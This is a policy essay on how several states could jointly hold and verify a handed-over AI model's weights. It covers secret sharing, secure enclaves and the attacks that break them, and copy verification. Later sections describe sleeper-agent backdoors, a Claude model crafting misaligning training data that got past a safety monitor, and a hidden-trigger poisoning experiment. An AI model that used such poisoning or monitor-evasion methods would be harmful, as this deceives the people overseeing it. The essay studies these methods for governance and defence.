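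Bostrom does propose some stronger protections, such as keeping the company's data centers, and even model weights, in other countries. American data centers could also be built to run only while they received signed messages from enough governments. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, for example, any six could shut the machines down by withholding their messages. This would give governments real control over the hardware, but that control would come from holding cryptographic keys, which a government could do without owning any shares. Storing weights abroad would also create the extra sites and copies that worry the first group of critics.

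Bostrom's model works best if governments adopt it before anyone has built a secret program. A lead state that already had one would have to move it into a company, which would be another kind of handover, and ask foreigners to invest in research it couldn't describe to them. Bostrom offers the model as a second-best option that governments could start on immediately. A share of the profits may be worth having for a country that would otherwise get nothing, but it is less than the veto that country would get under even the most modest form of international control.

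### Where the two sides part

Supporters and opponents of a handover disagree about six practical questions:

- Can several states hold the model weights together? Opponents of a split key can reply that someone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and that whoever runs the machines may then be able to copy them.
- Can the lead state show that it has kept no other copy? If it can't, the other members might pay for a joint program while the lead state quietly runs its own.
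- Who controls the chips and data centers? Supporters would rely on kill switches, while opponents doubt that these would hold out against the host state's police.
- Can the lead state share its secret findings safely? Supporters hope that members can govern with test results and a limited account of the methods. Opponents expect members to demand more.
- Can the program trust foreign staff? Much depends on whether the lead state will accept an ally's word about them.
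- Will the existing staff be loyal to the joint body? Some might welcome the change, but others might resign or go on taking orders from their old government.

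## Can several states jointly hold the model weights?

Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to enforce Forethought's rule that six of the nine founders must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. Joint control is harder to maintain after the vote, because the model then has to run on somebody's computers.

### Splitting a secret

Encryption scrambles a file using a key, a long random number, and anyone who has the key can unscramble the file. States that want joint control of a file can therefore focus on controlling the key. But if every state gets a copy of the key, any of them can open the file alone, and if only one state gets it, the others have to trust that state.

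Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) offers a solution. It begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six of them can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. (Nine founders with a threshold of six would need 126 locks and 56 keys each.) Shamir replaced the padlocks with simple geometry, using the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

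Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone, usually called the dealer, prepares the shares:

1. The dealer picks a random number, say 5, and writes down the line 7 + 5x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0.
2. The dealer works out the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 12, 17 and 22.
3. The dealer divides each result by 11 and keeps only the remainder. Mathematicians call this working modulo 11. The remainders are 1, 6 and 0, and these are the three shares.
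4. The dealer hands out the shares and destroys the line.

The first two people can now recover the secret. They know the line has the value 1 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 2, so it rises by 5 at each step. Its value at x = 0 is therefore 1 − 5 = −4, and adding 11 gives the secret, 7.

A person with one share learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line has the value 1 at x = 1. If the secret were 7, a slope of 5 would fit, and if it were 3, a slope of 9 would fit. Every possible secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one slope that fits, and all are equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret. A real scheme works the same way, but with a prime number far larger than 11.

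For a threshold of six, the dealer uses a curve with five random numbers in it instead of a line with one. Six points determine the curve, but five are consistent with every possible secret, so no group of five or fewer founders could decrypt the weights. Any four could block decryption by refusing to take part, since only five would remain. The founders could still decrypt the weights if three shares were accidentally lost.

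Shamir thought his method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but he also warned that vetoes can paralyse a group. Four of the nine founders could keep the model locked during an emergency because they disliked a proposed use, even if the other five urgently wanted it.

Shamir's method can also make the lead state's consent necessary, because important members can hold extra shares. If the United States holds four shares, the other eight founders hold one each, and the threshold is nine, the United States needs five partners, and the other eight together are one share short without it.

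The dealer, who creates and splits the key, is a weak point because it could keep a copy. In a handover, the dealer would naturally be the lead state, which already has the weights. The founders could instead have a sealed device generate and split the key while their representatives watch. That would guard against a dishonest dealer, but not against copies of the weights that the lead state had already made.

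### Split the key or split the weights?

Forethought writes that founders would receive "parts", which could mean parts of the key or parts of the weights, and the choice between them matters.

Splitting the key is the convenient option because each share is a short number that fits on a smart card, and the states can store the encrypted file in several places with little risk. But security depends on the encryption, and a thief can copy the encrypted file today, hoping to decrypt it years later.

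Officials had a new reason to worry about this in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptographic systems now in use. The NSA added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms. Both governments said there was no immediate threat. The discoveries may not affect the kind of encryption that would protect a stored file, but founders choosing encryption for the next decade would want to know whether they do.

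Simply cutting the file into nine pieces would be worse. Each founder would hold about 220 gigabytes of a two-terabyte model in readable form, and one lost piece would damage the model for everyone. Every founder would also have a veto, contrary to the two-thirds rule.

The founders could also apply Shamir's method to the weights themselves, treating the whole file as the secret. Each share would be as large as the original, so nine founders would need nine two-terabyte drives, which would cost little compared with training the model. No advance in code-breaking would help a thief who had five of the drives, because there would be no encryption to break. However, six governments would have to bring their drives together whenever they wanted the model. This seems practical for a dangerous model that the founders mean to lock away for years, but not for one they use every day.

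### A model in use

Encryption protects data in storage and in transit but "does nothing for data in use", as the security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Chips can't compute with weights they can't read, so to run the model, someone has to decrypt the weights and load them into the memory of many chips.

Shamir's "How to Share a Secret" illustrates split keys with a company whose checks need the approval of three executives. They insert their cards into a machine they all trust, which rebuilds the signature key, signs the check and destroys the key. The key exists only for a moment, whereas an AI model in service stays decrypted for weeks or months. Even if the states properly voted to start the model, the people who run the data center might later copy the weights out of memory without asking anyone. A split key alone therefore gives the states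 control over whether the model starts running but very little control afterwards.

Mathematicians know how to compute on data that stays encrypted, or to split a calculation among several computers so that none sees the whole input. Schneier calls these techniques expensive and esoteric. If they became efficient enough for the largest models, they would come close to solving the custody problem, because nine states could jointly run a model that none of them could read.

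#### Confidential computing

Chipmakers already sell a cheaper substitute called confidential computing. The processor sets aside a protected area, known as a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't look inside, so the company that runs the computer shouldn't be able to read what its customer is computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection covers model weights in the main processor, in the AI chips' memory and on the links between them.

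A distant customer needs proof that the enclave is genuine. The chip provides it through remote attestation, in which it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a study of AI on devices outside data centers, describes gatekeeping as the most useful role for enclaves there. The device must prove what state it is in before it receives the model or the key to it.

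Founders could combine this with their split key:

1. They agree on the exact software that may run the model, including limits on what may leave the machine, and record its fingerprint.
2. The machine starts up, and its chips sign a report of the software they have loaded.
3. Each founder checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the agreed one.
4. Founders who approve send their shares, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
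5. Once six shares have arrived, the enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. Answers leave the enclave, but weights don't.

If all this worked, the founders would control the model for as long as it ran. They could write the software to stop unless six of them renewed their approval every week.

The founders would have to protect more than the enclave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for securing the whole path from the user's encrypted question to the delivery of the answer. The answers are also a risk, because someone who can ask a model enough questions may be able to train an imitation of it without obtaining the weights. A joint body would therefore have to ration access to the model even if the weights were perfectly secure.

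#### Who vouches for the chip?

The check in step 3 relies on the manufacturer's word. The main suppliers of this technology are Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. If the United States were the lead state, the other eight founders would be relying on American companies to tell them whether it was cheating. The US government might be able to compel a company to certify a doctored chip, and the other founders would have trouble finding out.

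*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and produce claims about the chip's use that other states could verify. Aarne and Petrie take seriously the suspicion that a state might secretly weaken such a device, and recall long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. States could review an existing design together or draw up a new one, justifying each choice to one another. If they couldn't cooperate even that far, each bloc could build its own security processor, and the device would lock unless the two gave matching results. The blocs could also put one tamper-proof casing inside another, each made by a different side. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might be tolerable, for instance if security added 10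 percent to the price of the chip instead of 5.

They would also station inspectors from each bloc in the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one device in a thousand, someone who slipped in 1,000 doctored devices would have a 63 percent chance of getting caught. That is fairly reassuring for detecting secret training, which takes many chips, but it would not adequately protect the weights. As Aarne and Petrie point out, one compromised device may be enough to extract a model, and the same sampling would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it.

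#### Attackers inside the building

Even an honestly made chip may be vulnerable to someone with physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that Schneier says defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers. It required cheap equipment, a few minutes with the machine and control of its operating system. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers could also steal the keys that sign attestation reports and use them to bypass Nvidia's protection for AI chips. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its product still did not promise to stop such physical attacks, but Schneier holds that enclaves are meant to stop them.

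In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could undermine the protection on current Intel and AMD machines with one short visit to a server and $159 in parts. On Intel machines, the attacker could also forge attestation, so that a machine under their control passed as a trusted one. At step 3, the founders would then check the report, find nothing wrong and send their shares to the attacker. The researchers tested ordinary processors, not AI chips, but Nvidia's arrangement relies on attestation from both.

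De Meulemeester and colleagues also list who might get near enough to the hardware: data center workers, people who handle it in transit, and authorities that compel access. A host state could use any of these routes.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how whoever controls the host's software could read protected memory on AMD servers or forge attestation reports. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises a different gap, found by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. Attestation confirms which software a server runs but not where the server is, so an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the customer has checked a genuine one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

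Engineers can often repair faults in software and protocols, but the vulnerability of secure enclaves to physical attack will probably last longer because manufacturers accepted it on purpose. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, reports that designers have favoured enclaves that barely slow the computer down, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attack. Customers therefore have to trust the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. Chipmakers can make more resistant hardware when buyers ask for it. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant chips, described in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but they belong to its range for edge devices, not to the large processors that run leading models.

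Until something similar exists for data centers, the founders would need guards. Staff from several member states could watch every server hall around the clock and accompany anyone who opened a machine. That might work quite well against a bribed technician, who would have to touch the hardware, if only for a few minutes. It wouldn't stop a host state willing to seize the building. The enclaves would still be useful because they would keep out careless or curious operators, leaving the guards fewer people to watch.

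### The internet's root key

People from many countries already share control of the root key for DNSSEC, a security extension to the domain name system. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, and DNSSEC lets computers detect forged answers by checking a chain of digital signatures that starts from the root key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation based in California, looks after the key and uses it in formal ceremonies in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

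The key sits inside a tamper-resistant device that is never online and can erase the key if someone interferes with it. Each site has seven "crypto officers". The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the part of ICANN's operation that manages the root, requires three of them to be present before staff can activate the device. Seven other people hold shares of another key that unlocks the backups, and recovery requires five of them. None of these people may have ties to ICANN or to the companies that help run the root. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current holders, who come from 17 countries, including China, and only three are American.

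The arrangement has lasted since 2010. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes the script, logs and hours of camera footage from the August 2026 ceremony. So people from countries that distrust each other can share control of a key for years, in public, with fairly mundane problems. A key holder writing in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) mentions a broken safe lock that once delayed a ceremony by two days.

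The officers have less power than one would expect from the numbers, though. ICANN's staff perform the signing. An officer brings a metal key to a deposit box inside the facility that holds a card needed to help activate the device. The policy requires each site to store everything needed to use the root key, and it sets one published PIN for all the cards. Someone who controlled the building and forced open the boxes could therefore probably use the root key without the officers. The rules and the cameras would make this obvious. That may be enough protection for the internet, because ICANN can replace a compromised root key, but a joint body can't undo the theft of model weights by replacing them.

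Both sites are also in the United States. The APNIC writer worries that government action could keep foreign representatives out. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says that officers who need a US visa must keep one ready, since an emergency ceremony could take place within 48 to 72 hours. Founders of a joint body would do better to copy the backup system, whose holders keep their shares at home, and to send shares electronically so that officials don't have to enter the lead state.

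The larger difference between the root key and the model weights is in how people use them. The root key does a small job a few times a year inside a box that fits on a table. It is much easier to build a box that erases its contents when someone tampers with it than to protect a hall full of servers that technicians enter every day to replace broken parts.

### Two keys for nuclear weapons

The closest precedent between governments comes from NATO. In 1958 Britain agreed to host sixty American Thor missiles, which stayed until 1963. A British officer's key fired the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could use the weapon without the other.

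American control was weaker at some other allied bases. Members of Congress who toured them in late 1960 were alarmed to find allied aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs and ready to fly, in places with little more than one American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The lock is part of the weapon, and nobody can arm the weapon without a code that the United States controls. American bombs remain at allied air bases in Europe under this system. The United States would have to release the code and the ally would have to send its pilot before an allied aircraft could drop one.

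Governments have accepted for more than sixty years that a state can have a weapon on its soil that it cannot use. The earlier reliance on rules and sentries worked badly, which is a good reason to build the restraint into the weapon.

But the country that owns the bombs designed the locks, and they restrain the host countries. In a handover, the founders would mainly want to restrain the lead state, which built the model and whose companies probably built the chips. A stolen bomb also stays locked, whereas encryption no longer protects weights that a thief copies after they are decrypted.

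Britain's key also controlled only the Thor missiles. The United States had bombers and missiles elsewhere that it could launch without asking Britain, just as a lead state could run a hidden copy of the weights.

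## Can anyone show that no other copies remain?

A split key protects only the copies that were encrypted with it, so the founders would want proof that no other copy exists. Nobody knows how to provide that proof. The founders could collect evidence that a hidden copy is less likely, and they could make any hidden copy less useful.

### How fast a copy can leave

A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, or 32 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, ordinary equipment in a data center, carries 10 billion bits a second. The whole model could be copied out over that link in 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes, and the original would look unchanged. Access logs might record the transfer, but the lead state runs the computers that keep them.

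Even an honest lead state might struggle to list all its copies. Every data center that serves the model needs a copy, and engineers keep backups and save versions during training. Companies also make variants for internal use. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, mentions versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. It urges companies to keep an inventory of such models and cites one that Anthropic published in February 2026. That inventory appears to group variants under the name of the main model. If a handover agreement relied on a list like that, a version without safeguards could remain on a research server even if nobody had lied.

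### What inspectors could check in South Africa

South Africa gave up a secret nuclear weapons program and convinced outsiders that it had. It built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and did not disclose them until March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) never saw the bombs intact.

Inspectors could still check South Africa's account, because enriched uranium is hard to make and doesn't disappear. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have produced, and compared this with what the country still had. The figures didn't match at first, and the agency accepted them only after a long study of the records. Each bomb used roughly 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so a hidden bomb would have left a large gap between the two figures.

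*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the IAEA generally combines such accounting with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. It judges that inspectors could already visit data centers in the same way, although visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. But the accounting has no equivalent for weights, because a program that trained one model would have used the same electricity and chips whether it now had one copy or fifty.

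South Africa's bomb designs are a closer comparison. The program destroyed its technical documents, but no inspector could have proved that nobody kept a copy. Other governments could accept this uncertainty because a design is useless without the uranium. Model weights similarly require chips to run, so most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips.

### Looking for the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of an AI agreement into preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They conclude that finding undeclared chips would be the first of these to fail as dangerous systems came to need less computing power. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and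 attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch couldn't identify.

Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden copy could run on far fewer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 50 of them would have just enough to hold the hypothetical 4-terabyte model. At the same power per chip, they would draw 50 kilowatts, or 0.5% of the 10-megawatt threshold. A working installation would need somewhat more but would still fit in a room. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would prohibit such an installation, but inspectors would still have to find it.

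Fifty chips couldn't run the model for a whole army or train its successor. Monitoring of chips can therefore limit the scale at which a hidden copy runs, even if nobody finds it. The copy would also become outdated if the joint body kept building better models. But a few chips might still be enough to look for weaknesses in another country's computer networks, one of the uses governments fear most.

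Checking the AI systems that a state openly runs would do little to show that no other copies remain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state could use other systems out of public view, for example in cyberattacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring every copy of a model is difficult because the monitors would first have to know about all of them. It suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and watching that building closely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that crosses the link between a data center and the outside world. Such a record could help the founders investigate a suspicious transfer after the handover, but it would miss a drive that someone carried out of the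 building and any copy that left before the recording began.

People may be the best source of evidence about the years before the handover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects interviews and whistleblower programs to work well and notes their strong precedent. The 28 mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also include ways of finding covert projects. Interviews would probably be better at uncovering a secret data center than a secret copy, because a data center needs builders, technicians and users, any of whom might talk, while one trusted engineer could copy the file.

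### Proving that a machine is empty

The founders could learn more about machines they already know of. Suppose the lead state wants to return a data center to civilian use and says it has deleted the weights. Computer scientists have developed a test called a proof of secure erasure, which works by filling a device's memory. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the simplest version:

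1. The inspectors find out how much the device can store, say 4 terabytes.
2. They send it 4 terabytes of random data.
3. They ask for the data back and compare it with what they sent.

Inspectors can send a device enough random data to fill its memory, then ask for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can return all of it only by overwriting whatever was there. Sending so much data is slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes a later method in which the inspectors send a short random value and the device calculates a very large table from it. The inspectors then ask for random entries, and the device must answer faster than it could recalculate them.

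A second machine can defeat the basic test by storing the random data and supplying the answers while the first machine keeps the weights. Early methods therefore assumed that the device was isolated during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that three newer methods are secure even with an outside accomplice, provided the device's link to the accomplice is fairly slow. Links inside an AI data center are extremely fast, so inspectors would probably have to disconnect the machines and test them separately. They would also have to look for extra drives, because the test covers only the memory they know about.

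If they did all this well, they could show that a particular machine no longer held the weights, but they would not learn whether a drive in a safe elsewhere held a copy. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) describes the general problem that a server cannot prove it kept no backup, because nobody can detect the copying of ordinary data.

Coiteux-Roy and Wolf then ask whether quantum physics could help, since reading a quantum state can disturb it. In their scheme, the owner encodes the data in quantum particles and hides "trap" bits at random places among them. To prove deletion, the server measures all the particles in a way that destroys the data but preserves the traps, and publishes the results. If someone had read much of the data earlier, some of the traps would probably come out wrong. Someone who read only one bit would usually escape notice, so the scheme is only partly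 secure. Even a perfect version wouldn't help with a handover, because the protection starts when the owner sends the data in quantum form, and the weights began as ordinary files on the lead state's own computers.

### How well the weights were guarded

The founders could also ask how hard it would have been for an outsider to steal a copy. The usual scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

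| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

SL5 is worded more weakly than the other levels. A system reaches it if someone could *plausibly* claim that it would stop such operations.

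The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to write a building plan for the highest security level, SL5. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The weights would sit in a "weight enclave", a group of machines with no connection to the internet. Only approved software could run there, and at least two authorised people would have to be present in the secure area.

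Hardware would also cap how much data could leave the enclave each second. With an illustrative cap of one megabit a second, the hypothetical model would take about a year to leave instead of 53 minutes, but roughly 20,000 words of text could still leave every second. Thiergart and colleagues point out that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. The cap might hinder a program whose AI systems did most of its research, since those systems would produce a great deal of material.

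Companies seem to be well short of this. In August 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and reported that Google DeepMind claimed SL2. Anthropic's standard did not cover some insiders who could get access to the systems that handle weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, but this was the author's own judgment, given without evidence. It also notes that Anthropic already limits outgoing data, though through its network rather than hardware.

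If company security is at about SL3, a foreign intelligence service may already have a copy of any model that began in a company. The founders couldn't confirm this, because a competent thief would keep the theft secret. Moving the program into a government building would protect it only against later theft, and there may be no suitable building. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading AI system and defend it against the most capable states. Arnold (2025) adds in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centers take years to build.

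Nevo proposes starting with small prototypes that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, they could house a model that was found to be critical only after training. A joint body would need more or less the same thing in its first months. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

The scale also does not cover copying by the lead state itself. All five levels describe protection against outsiders and disloyal staff. A program at SL5 could still make an extra copy on its own government's orders, and its security would help to hide that copy.

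### Sites in several countries

Forethought's plan would put half the project's computing power outside the United States. The draft standard allows several sites, but each must meet all the requirements, and the model would be only as well protected as it is at the weakest site.

Each weight enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave to another. Transfers too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. To run the model in four countries, the founders would need four guarded copies and a courier service, and they would have to account for every drive.

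Training would be harder, because machines that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across several sites may be impossible under these rules. They speculate that sites could instead train separately and exchange updates by courier once a day. The founders would probably have to either train each model in one country, regardless of how many chips were elsewhere, or accept less security than SL5.

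The draft covers sites that are far apart but not sites under different governments. Nevo's list of ways to steal weights includes armed break-ins and military takeover, and a host state could attempt either with its own police. The draft also leaves open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and a joint body would need that help from several governments.

Some of the rules would adapt quite well. Wherever a network connects two sites outside the enclaves, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The founders could buy one from an American company and the other from a company in another member state. The draft's ban on cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment in the secure areas could cause trouble with inspectors, because many verification proposals rely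 on tamper-proof cameras near the chips. The founders would need an exception for sealed cameras, and their security staff would have good reasons to dislike it.

### Is the delivered model the real one?

The receiving states would also worry that the lead state might give them an inferior model or one it had tampered with.

The founders could easily check that they had received the model they were shown. Inspectors would compute a digital fingerprint of the file running in the lead state's data center and compare it with the fingerprint of the delivered file, since changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. But the lead state could show them its second-best model. To guard against that, the founders could compare the model's performance with the program's old test results, and ask whether the program's spending on chips and electricity should have produced something better. The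 lead state would supply most of those records, so interviews with staff would matter too.

Tampering is harder to rule out. A model can behave normally in every test and then act differently when it meets a particular phrase or situation. A lead state could use this to make a model secretly favour that state's interests in a crisis or leave weaknesses in the software it writes for other members. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that China might sabotage American models, and cites "sleeper agent" models built by researchers that appeared harmless in evaluations and misbehaved later. A government handing over its own model could plant such behaviour much more easily than a foreign saboteur, because it controls the training.

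Audits catch some cases of sabotage. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic asked a human auditor, working with an automated one, to identify the saboteurs among five models. The auditor was more than 97 percent sure about the three real saboteurs, but these models did not try to hide. The auditor put the chance of sabotage at under 50 percent for the two harmless models and found some warning signs that would need following up. A government deciding whether to rely on a foreign model would want much more reassurance.

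The founders might also ask for the training data and screen it for anything suspicious. Two findings from autumn 2026 suggest that a clean result wouldn't prove the data harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't want. The data had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded.

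Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the effect of doctored data can depend on the other data it is mixed with. In a harmless demonstration, they tried to make a small model answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. The doctored examples contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. A model trained on the same examples plus a much larger amount of clean data of the same kind answered in German to most prompts with that name and to none of the other prompts tested. An inspector who tested the doctored examples separately would have judged them harmless.

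Both experiments used small models, and screening is only one of several defenses, so neither proves that a lead state could hide a loyalty in a leading model. But the state would have advantages the researchers lacked, including years to prepare and the option of handing over an edited version of the data. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data screened before it enters an SL5 site, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

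The founders could respond by training small models on the full data mixture, keeping their own tests secret from the lead state, and giving the delivered model little authority at first. A more thorough response would be to use the delivered model only until they had jointly trained a successor on data that all of them had examined. They could agree on custody of the new weights before any existed, and any hidden copy of the old model would gradually matter less. The lead state would have to contribute its training methods and a great many chips, and the founders would still depend on a model they couldn't fully check until the successor was ready.

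## Who controls chips and data centers on national soil?

To train a successor together, the founders would need many chips, and most of the world's AI chips are already in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, mainly from customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 was there, against about 10 percent in China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the US share at 75 percent, using Epoch AI data from May 2025 that covered large clusters of chips. By either estimate, the other eight founders in Forethought's plan have little of the world's AI computing power.

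Two of those eight, Australia and South Korea, had no large AI site known to be operating in mid-2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seemed to have less computing power than one site that Anthropic uses in Indiana.

This makes it hard to put half of the project's computing power outside the United States, as Forethought proposes. Suppose the other G7 countries had contributed every chip they had in October 2025, equivalent to 79,000 H100s, and the United States had matched them. The project would have had about 15 percent of the computing power that the United States had alone. This estimate is rough, since France and Italy aren't founders and some founders aren't in the G7. A project that small would soon fall behind. The founders would probably have to start with nearly all the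 machines in the lead state and make the even split a target for later years.

Foreign ownership further complicates control of data centers. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, regardless of its location. Japanese police can enter a Microsoft data center in Japan, but the US government can put pressure on the company's head office. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that neither a company's headquarters nor a site's location is enough to establish government control. The Blueprint advises its proposed partnership to rely as little as possible on computing power that is foreign-owned or located in non-member states. A joint body would have similar reasons to own its foreign sites outright.

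### The chips can move, but the building can't

The largest AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In September 2026, Epoch put the power available to the site's computers at 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Nobody can ship the power lines, transformers and cooling systems that such a site needs, but workers could take the chips out of their racks and fly them to another country.

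Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment, including chips, makes up about 80 percent of the cost of building a data center. Most of the money therefore goes into equipment that could be moved, although much of the wait is for power at a fixed site.

By one estimate, a major operator typically needs 24 months in the United States to get from project approval to running chips, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning and land permits. Some projects go much faster, and the first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had power after 13 months. But large transformers alone take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Companies can save a year or more by generating power on site with gas turbines, though this costs more and is difficult to do for the largest sites.

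A new site might be small compared with the largest sites by the time it opened. Epoch found that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued for the 42 months a German project takes, the largest site would then have about 18 times the power capacity of today's largest.

The founders could increase the allies' share of the hardware without moving any existing machines. Companies replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so the project could send each new generation to allied sites instead of replacing the hardware at American ones. That would work only if the allied sites had power ready. An allied government that wants a real share of the hardware could start on grid connections and transformers now, before any agreement exists and without paying for the chips.

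The United Arab Emirates builds data centers in about 22 months, faster than any of the other nine countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied. But it isn't one of Forethought's founding countries, and Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site there. By one estimate, war insurance in the Gulf became nineteen times more expensive after fighting began in 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to hurt a rival. A host state therefore has to be able to defend the building as well as promise not to seize it.

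### American chips on allied soil

The United States restricts AI chip exports according to how far it trusts the destination country. Since October 2023 the Commerce Department has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, Russia and a few dozen other countries, including the Gulf states, but generally not to close allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world, with lighter treatment for 18 allies and partners. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

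On that pattern, a joint body could equip a data center in any of the eight allied founder states without a licence for the chips themselves, but it would need one for a site in the Emirates. Buying directly from the factory wouldn't avoid this requirement. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the American rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

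A site in China would be much harder to equip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the rules the Commerce Department adopted in January 2026 for selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to Chinese buyers. The department decides case by case. Sellers must identify who will use the chips, including anyone who connects remotely, and must prevent resale. Total shipments to China can't exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users, and the chips must pass through an American laboratory so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff.

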